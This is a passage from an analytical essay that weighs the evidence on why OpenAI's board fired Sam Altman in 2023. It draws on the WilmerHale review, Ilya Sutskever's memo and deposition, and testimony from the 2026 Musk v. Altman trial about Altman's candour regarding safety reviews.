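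WilmerHale did not produce a written report, according to The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026. Farrow said that he and Marantz had confirmed that the findings were "kept to oral briefings", which legal experts they consulted found extraordinary. The published inquiries into Enron and WorldCom ran to hundreds of pages. OpenAI's own summary is consistent with The New Yorker's account. In it, OpenAI said that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times and did not mention a report.

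Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had been briefed, but a person with direct knowledge of the matter called that a lie. Farrow thought Altman's claim appeared to be untrue, though he allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. If the anonymous person is right, later directors have been overseeing Altman without a full account of why their predecessors stopped trusting him.

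The summary's exact wording is also harder to rely on without a written report, because outsiders can't check whether "product safety" was WilmerHale's phrase or the committee's, or what qualifications the lawyers attached to it. The most believable parts of the summary are those OpenAI had no incentive to publish, mainly that trust had broken down and that the prior board had described its reasons accurately. The company had an incentive to say that safety and finances were not involved, because customers and investors would have worried otherwise. Toner's statement supports the company's account on the pace of development, and Shear's denial of any "specific disagreement on safety" partly supports it on safety. The only support on finances is Lightcap's memo, which also came from the company.

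### The replies

Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement on the day the summary came out. They hoped the new board would hold OpenAI accountable to its mission, and said they had told WilmerHale that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." They did not name Altman or give examples, but they clearly meant him. Two of the four directors who voted to fire him had now publicly complained of manipulation, as Swisher's sources had on the first night. The statement also shows that WilmerHale had heard this complaint, which makes its absence from the published findings more noticeable.

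In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that they stood by their decision. They also said that later events, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, were a bad sign for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, agreeing that AI needs effective regulation but rejecting the two women's account of events at OpenAI. They wrote that both women had given the review "ample input" and that it had rejected the idea that "any kind of" AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman.

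Taylor and Summers had heard the briefings and their critics had not, so their view deserves some weight. But "any kind of" safety concern is considerably broader than "product safety or security". It includes a worry that the published findings leave open, that the board could not trust what it was told about safety. Marcus was right to object that they were attacking a straw man, because the prior board had complained about candour and had never claimed to be acting on an immediate danger. Taylor and Summers also left out the finding about the breakdown in trust.

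OpenAI responded similarly to Toner's accusation about safety processes, saying it was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues" and pointing to the review. In their article, Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. He may have been, but this is weak evidence of how he had treated the previous board, because he had just lost his job for a few days over a lack of candour.

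## What directors, documents and testimony later showed, December 2023 to 2026

The first detailed accounts of the board's reasons came from anonymous sources. In December 2023, The Washington Post reported that senior staff's complaints about Altman's allegedly abusive behaviour had been a major factor in his firing. In March 2024, The New York Times reported that Murati had questioned Altman's management in a private memo to him and also taken her concerns to the board.

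Murati replied that she had never approached the board. She said individual directors had asked her about Altman, and she had told them nothing he did not already know. Her reply now looks accurate but incomplete, because much of her evidence reached the directors through Sutskever.

### Toner's account and the books

In May 2024 Toner became the first of the four directors to explain the vote in detail, in a podcast interview that Fortune called her first extensive remarks since the firing. She said Altman had released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper he disliked, he misled other directors to try to get her off the board. She added that two executives had described "psychological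 abuse" to the board and supplied screenshots.

Only one of these charges, the one about safety processes, is directly about safety. OpenAI answered by pointing to the WilmerHale review.

Testimony from Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, has since supported the charge about ChatGPT. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her as saying that "the entire board" had raised concerns about the launch. Zilis has four children with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time of her testimony, but she also considered Altman a friend and had texted him in support after the firing.

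Toner's charge about the startup fund also appears in *The Optimist* (2025) by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders' accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI of an excerpt from the book, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund. Altman said he did not benefit from it, which may be true but doesn't explain why the directors had to find out for themselves.

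Karen Hao published her own book on the company, *Empire of AI*, the same year. Fortune (2025), citing an article of hers in The Atlantic, reported that Murati and Sutskever had both questioned whether Altman was suited to his job.

### Sutskever's memo

On 1 October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charitable mission of OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. The published pages of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* are the best single source on how the firing came about, because Sutskever voted for it and answered questions about a document he had written beforehand.

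Sutskever had already discussed Altman with the three outside directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo and sent it to the three by a form of disappearing email. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Sutskever answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate.

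Ilya Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left. He said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had also written that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. The memo named several other people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever had not spoken to some of the people whose experiences he described, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about speaking to them. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of her time on these gaps, and Sutskever told her he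 had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

But he did not withdraw the accusation. When asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view on one disputed episode, he said no. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little reason to exaggerate the case against its chief executive.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages at the board's request, using internal messages, documents and photographs. Sutskever had also written a separate memo criticising Brockman, which may explain the difference in length. In the dossier, he and his colleagues accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative,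 and Untrustworthy*, an International Business Times summary of the investigation, said the case rested on a pattern of behaviour rather than "a single policy disagreement".

Farrow and Marantz also obtained more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead. Tech Brew reported that the documents the two reporters had seen described a company that weakened or abandoned its safety commitments under commercial pressure. Amodei's notes are poor evidence about the vote, since he had left OpenAI nearly three years earlier to start a competitor, Anthropic.

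### Testimony at the trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The jury watched video depositions from Murati, Toner and McCauley, and Sutskever and Altman testified in person. Sworn testimony is better evidence than anonymous quotes, though the witnesses were recalling events more than two years old, and both sides' lawyers chose the questions.

Toner said there had been "no one single cause". In testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said it started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

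McCauley grouped the board's concerns into lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior leaders. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, also reported that she considered this urgent because she doubted that the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

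McCauley's account is close to a description of lost trust, but the directors' views about AI made that loss more serious. In text messages shown at the trial, Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". This was her description of their position, written in the middle of the night during a fight over who would run the company, but she had just spent hours listening to them.

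Murati said that Altman told people contradictory things and undermined her, and that her issue with him was not about safety but about "Sam creating chaos". Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* quoted her calling her concerns "completely management related". Murati wanted Altman back because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him, and she thought the board had not followed a process people could trust. Toner complained that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

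Altman denied lying. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. His denial is mainly about what he intended, but directors may be unable to rely on a chief executive who tells different people what they want to hear, even if he doesn't think of it as deception.

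Sutskever's reversal during the crisis does little to undermine his memo. He testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition, he said the process had been rushed because the board was "inexperienced", and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

### The three GPT-4 enhancements

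One episode in Hagey's book shows why people still disagree about whether the firing was about safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review potentially risky models before release. In winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

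Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* described the release in India as one of the red flags that led to the firing. Microsoft seems to have skipped the approval, so the charge against Altman is that he kept quiet about it. The charge about the enhancements is more serious because he had told the directors something false.

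Even if the directors had fired Altman only for this statement, they would not have been responding to a specific safety alarm. Nobody is reported to have found the two unapproved enhancements dangerous, and a feature may lack approval only because the committee has not reviewed it yet.

The directors would have objected mainly to Altman's statement, not to the pace of releases. If the committee had approved all three enhancements, OpenAI could have released them just as quickly without the directors objecting. Altman may have made the statement because he was in a hurry.

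A firing over this statement would have been about a loss of trust on a subject that matters a great deal for safety. The directors relied on Altman to tell them what the committee had decided, and they could no longer do so. Such a firing could fairly be described as being about safety oversight, but not about a dangerous product.

A single false statement could be a mistake. Altman might have misheard, or assumed the other two approvals were a formality, and his general reply at the trial about "misunderstandings" would cover this case. Firing a chief executive over one such error would have been an overreaction.

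It is harder to believe this was a mistake because Murati described a similar one a year later. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to The New Yorker. Jason Kwon, who then headed the legal department, had told her something different. Murati called the mismatch a "misalignment", though the rest of her answer was stronger.

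Sutskever included this episode in his memo, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati. But he had not spoken to Kwon, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Murati is the better witness, since Altman had spoken to her directly. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without the committee's review and that Altman had told the board the model didn't need it.

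Toner took this as a failure to give the board candid and complete information about safety risks. Murati, to whom Altman had allegedly lied, described her complaints as being about management. They did not necessarily disagree about what had happened, but Toner had to judge whether the company was being careful, while Murati had to run it without being able to rely on what Altman told her.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave the jury an argument for Toner's view. He was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer said a nonprofit board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but his argument is still good. Safety reviews are useful mainly because nobody knows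 beforehand which models are safe, and a chief executive who misreports them makes them less useful whatever the result.

The enhancements explain only part of the firing. The directors also objected to how Altman handled the startup fund, ChatGPT, Toner's board seat and his executives, and most of that had little to do with safety. Their complaint was about his honesty in general, though his statements about safety reviews probably mattered most to OpenAI's mission.

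### Swisher's claims against the later evidence

Swisher was right that Sutskever was "at the center of this". He wanted Altman gone before the others did, approached Toner and wrote the memo. Microsoft had reached the same conclusion by that Sunday. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026).

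Swisher's claim that Sutskever "got the board on his side" is a little too simple. The outside directors asked him for evidence, and Toner had her own reasons for distrusting Altman, going back to the GPT-4 approvals. Sutskever's testimony does not support Swisher's later speculation that D'Angelo might have been protecting his own AI company. Sutskever recalled that it was probably D'Angelo who asked for the screenshots, as a director would if he wanted to check a serious accusation.

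The rivalry "over role and influence" was also real. In the memo, Sutskever complained that Altman had undermined him and set him against Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, by telling them conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati, who had no such rivalry with Pachocki, described the same habit in her testimony. Her account makes it less likely that Sutskever was simply losing influence and calling it dishonesty.

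Toner's testimony confirms Swisher's report of tension between her and Altman. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Altman asked to speak to her about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He had some reason to be annoyed, since even Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and at one point supported asking her to leave. Sutskever and Toner were therefore less firmly allied than Swisher's first posts implied.

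The more damaging accusation is that Altman was dishonest in trying to remove Toner. McCauley testified that he had misled another director about it, TechCrunch reported. Swisher guessed in November 2023 that Altman "might've been sneaky" over Toner, which was nearly right, but she treated it as a minor fault. The directors saw it as an example of the behaviour that worried them, because he was using false information to change the membership of the board that supervised him.

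Swisher's report that the directors found Altman "manipulative" has held up best. Sutskever's memo and the accounts of Toner, McCauley and Murati all support some version of it. But the directors had particular statements in mind, some of them about safety reviews, so their complaint was more specific than she had reported.

The DevDay explanation has held up worst. Toner and McCauley attributed the vote to concerns about Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and the executives' complaints, and Sutskever had wanted him out for at least a year before the conference. The departure of directors friendly to Altman and the screenshots influenced the timing of the vote more than the launch of a chatbot store at DevDay did.

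Swisher's sources did not mention that GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced at DevDay, was the model he had allegedly said did not need a safety review. People at OpenAI who complained that he was "pushing too far, too fast" that day may have known about the missing review, though nothing in her posts suggests it. If they did, the conference mattered partly because of what he had said about the model.

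The dispute over speed and money also predated DevDay. In September 2022 Murati wrote a list of complaints that she apparently shared with Altman. She wrote that OpenAI was under constant pressure to change priorities and that its approach in practice was to "do-everything and do it fast". She added that the company's main goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman didn't mind how it got there. The tension between growth and caution that Swisher's sources described was real. But Murati was complaining about disorder rather than danger, and her list does not show that the directors voted to fire Altman because of the pace.

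The largest omission in Swisher's reporting that week was Murati's role in the firing. Murati supplied Sutskever with most of his evidence, and Toner testified that her conversations with the board were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". In public, however, she was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding that the directors resign. A reporter watching from outside, or talking mostly to people who wanted Altman back, would naturally have assumed she supported him.

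Swisher also did not report that the directors had a 52-page memo. On the first night, she had asked for specifics and for evidence that they had raised their concerns with Altman. The directors had specifics but kept them private, and Swisher had little chance of seeing the memo because its author had sent it by disappearing email. On the Sunday, the directors said publicly that Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had kept them from supervising the company properly, but they gave no examples that a reporter could check. Murati had raised her own concerns directly with Altman a year earlier, but the directors fired him without giving him a chance to answer the memo.
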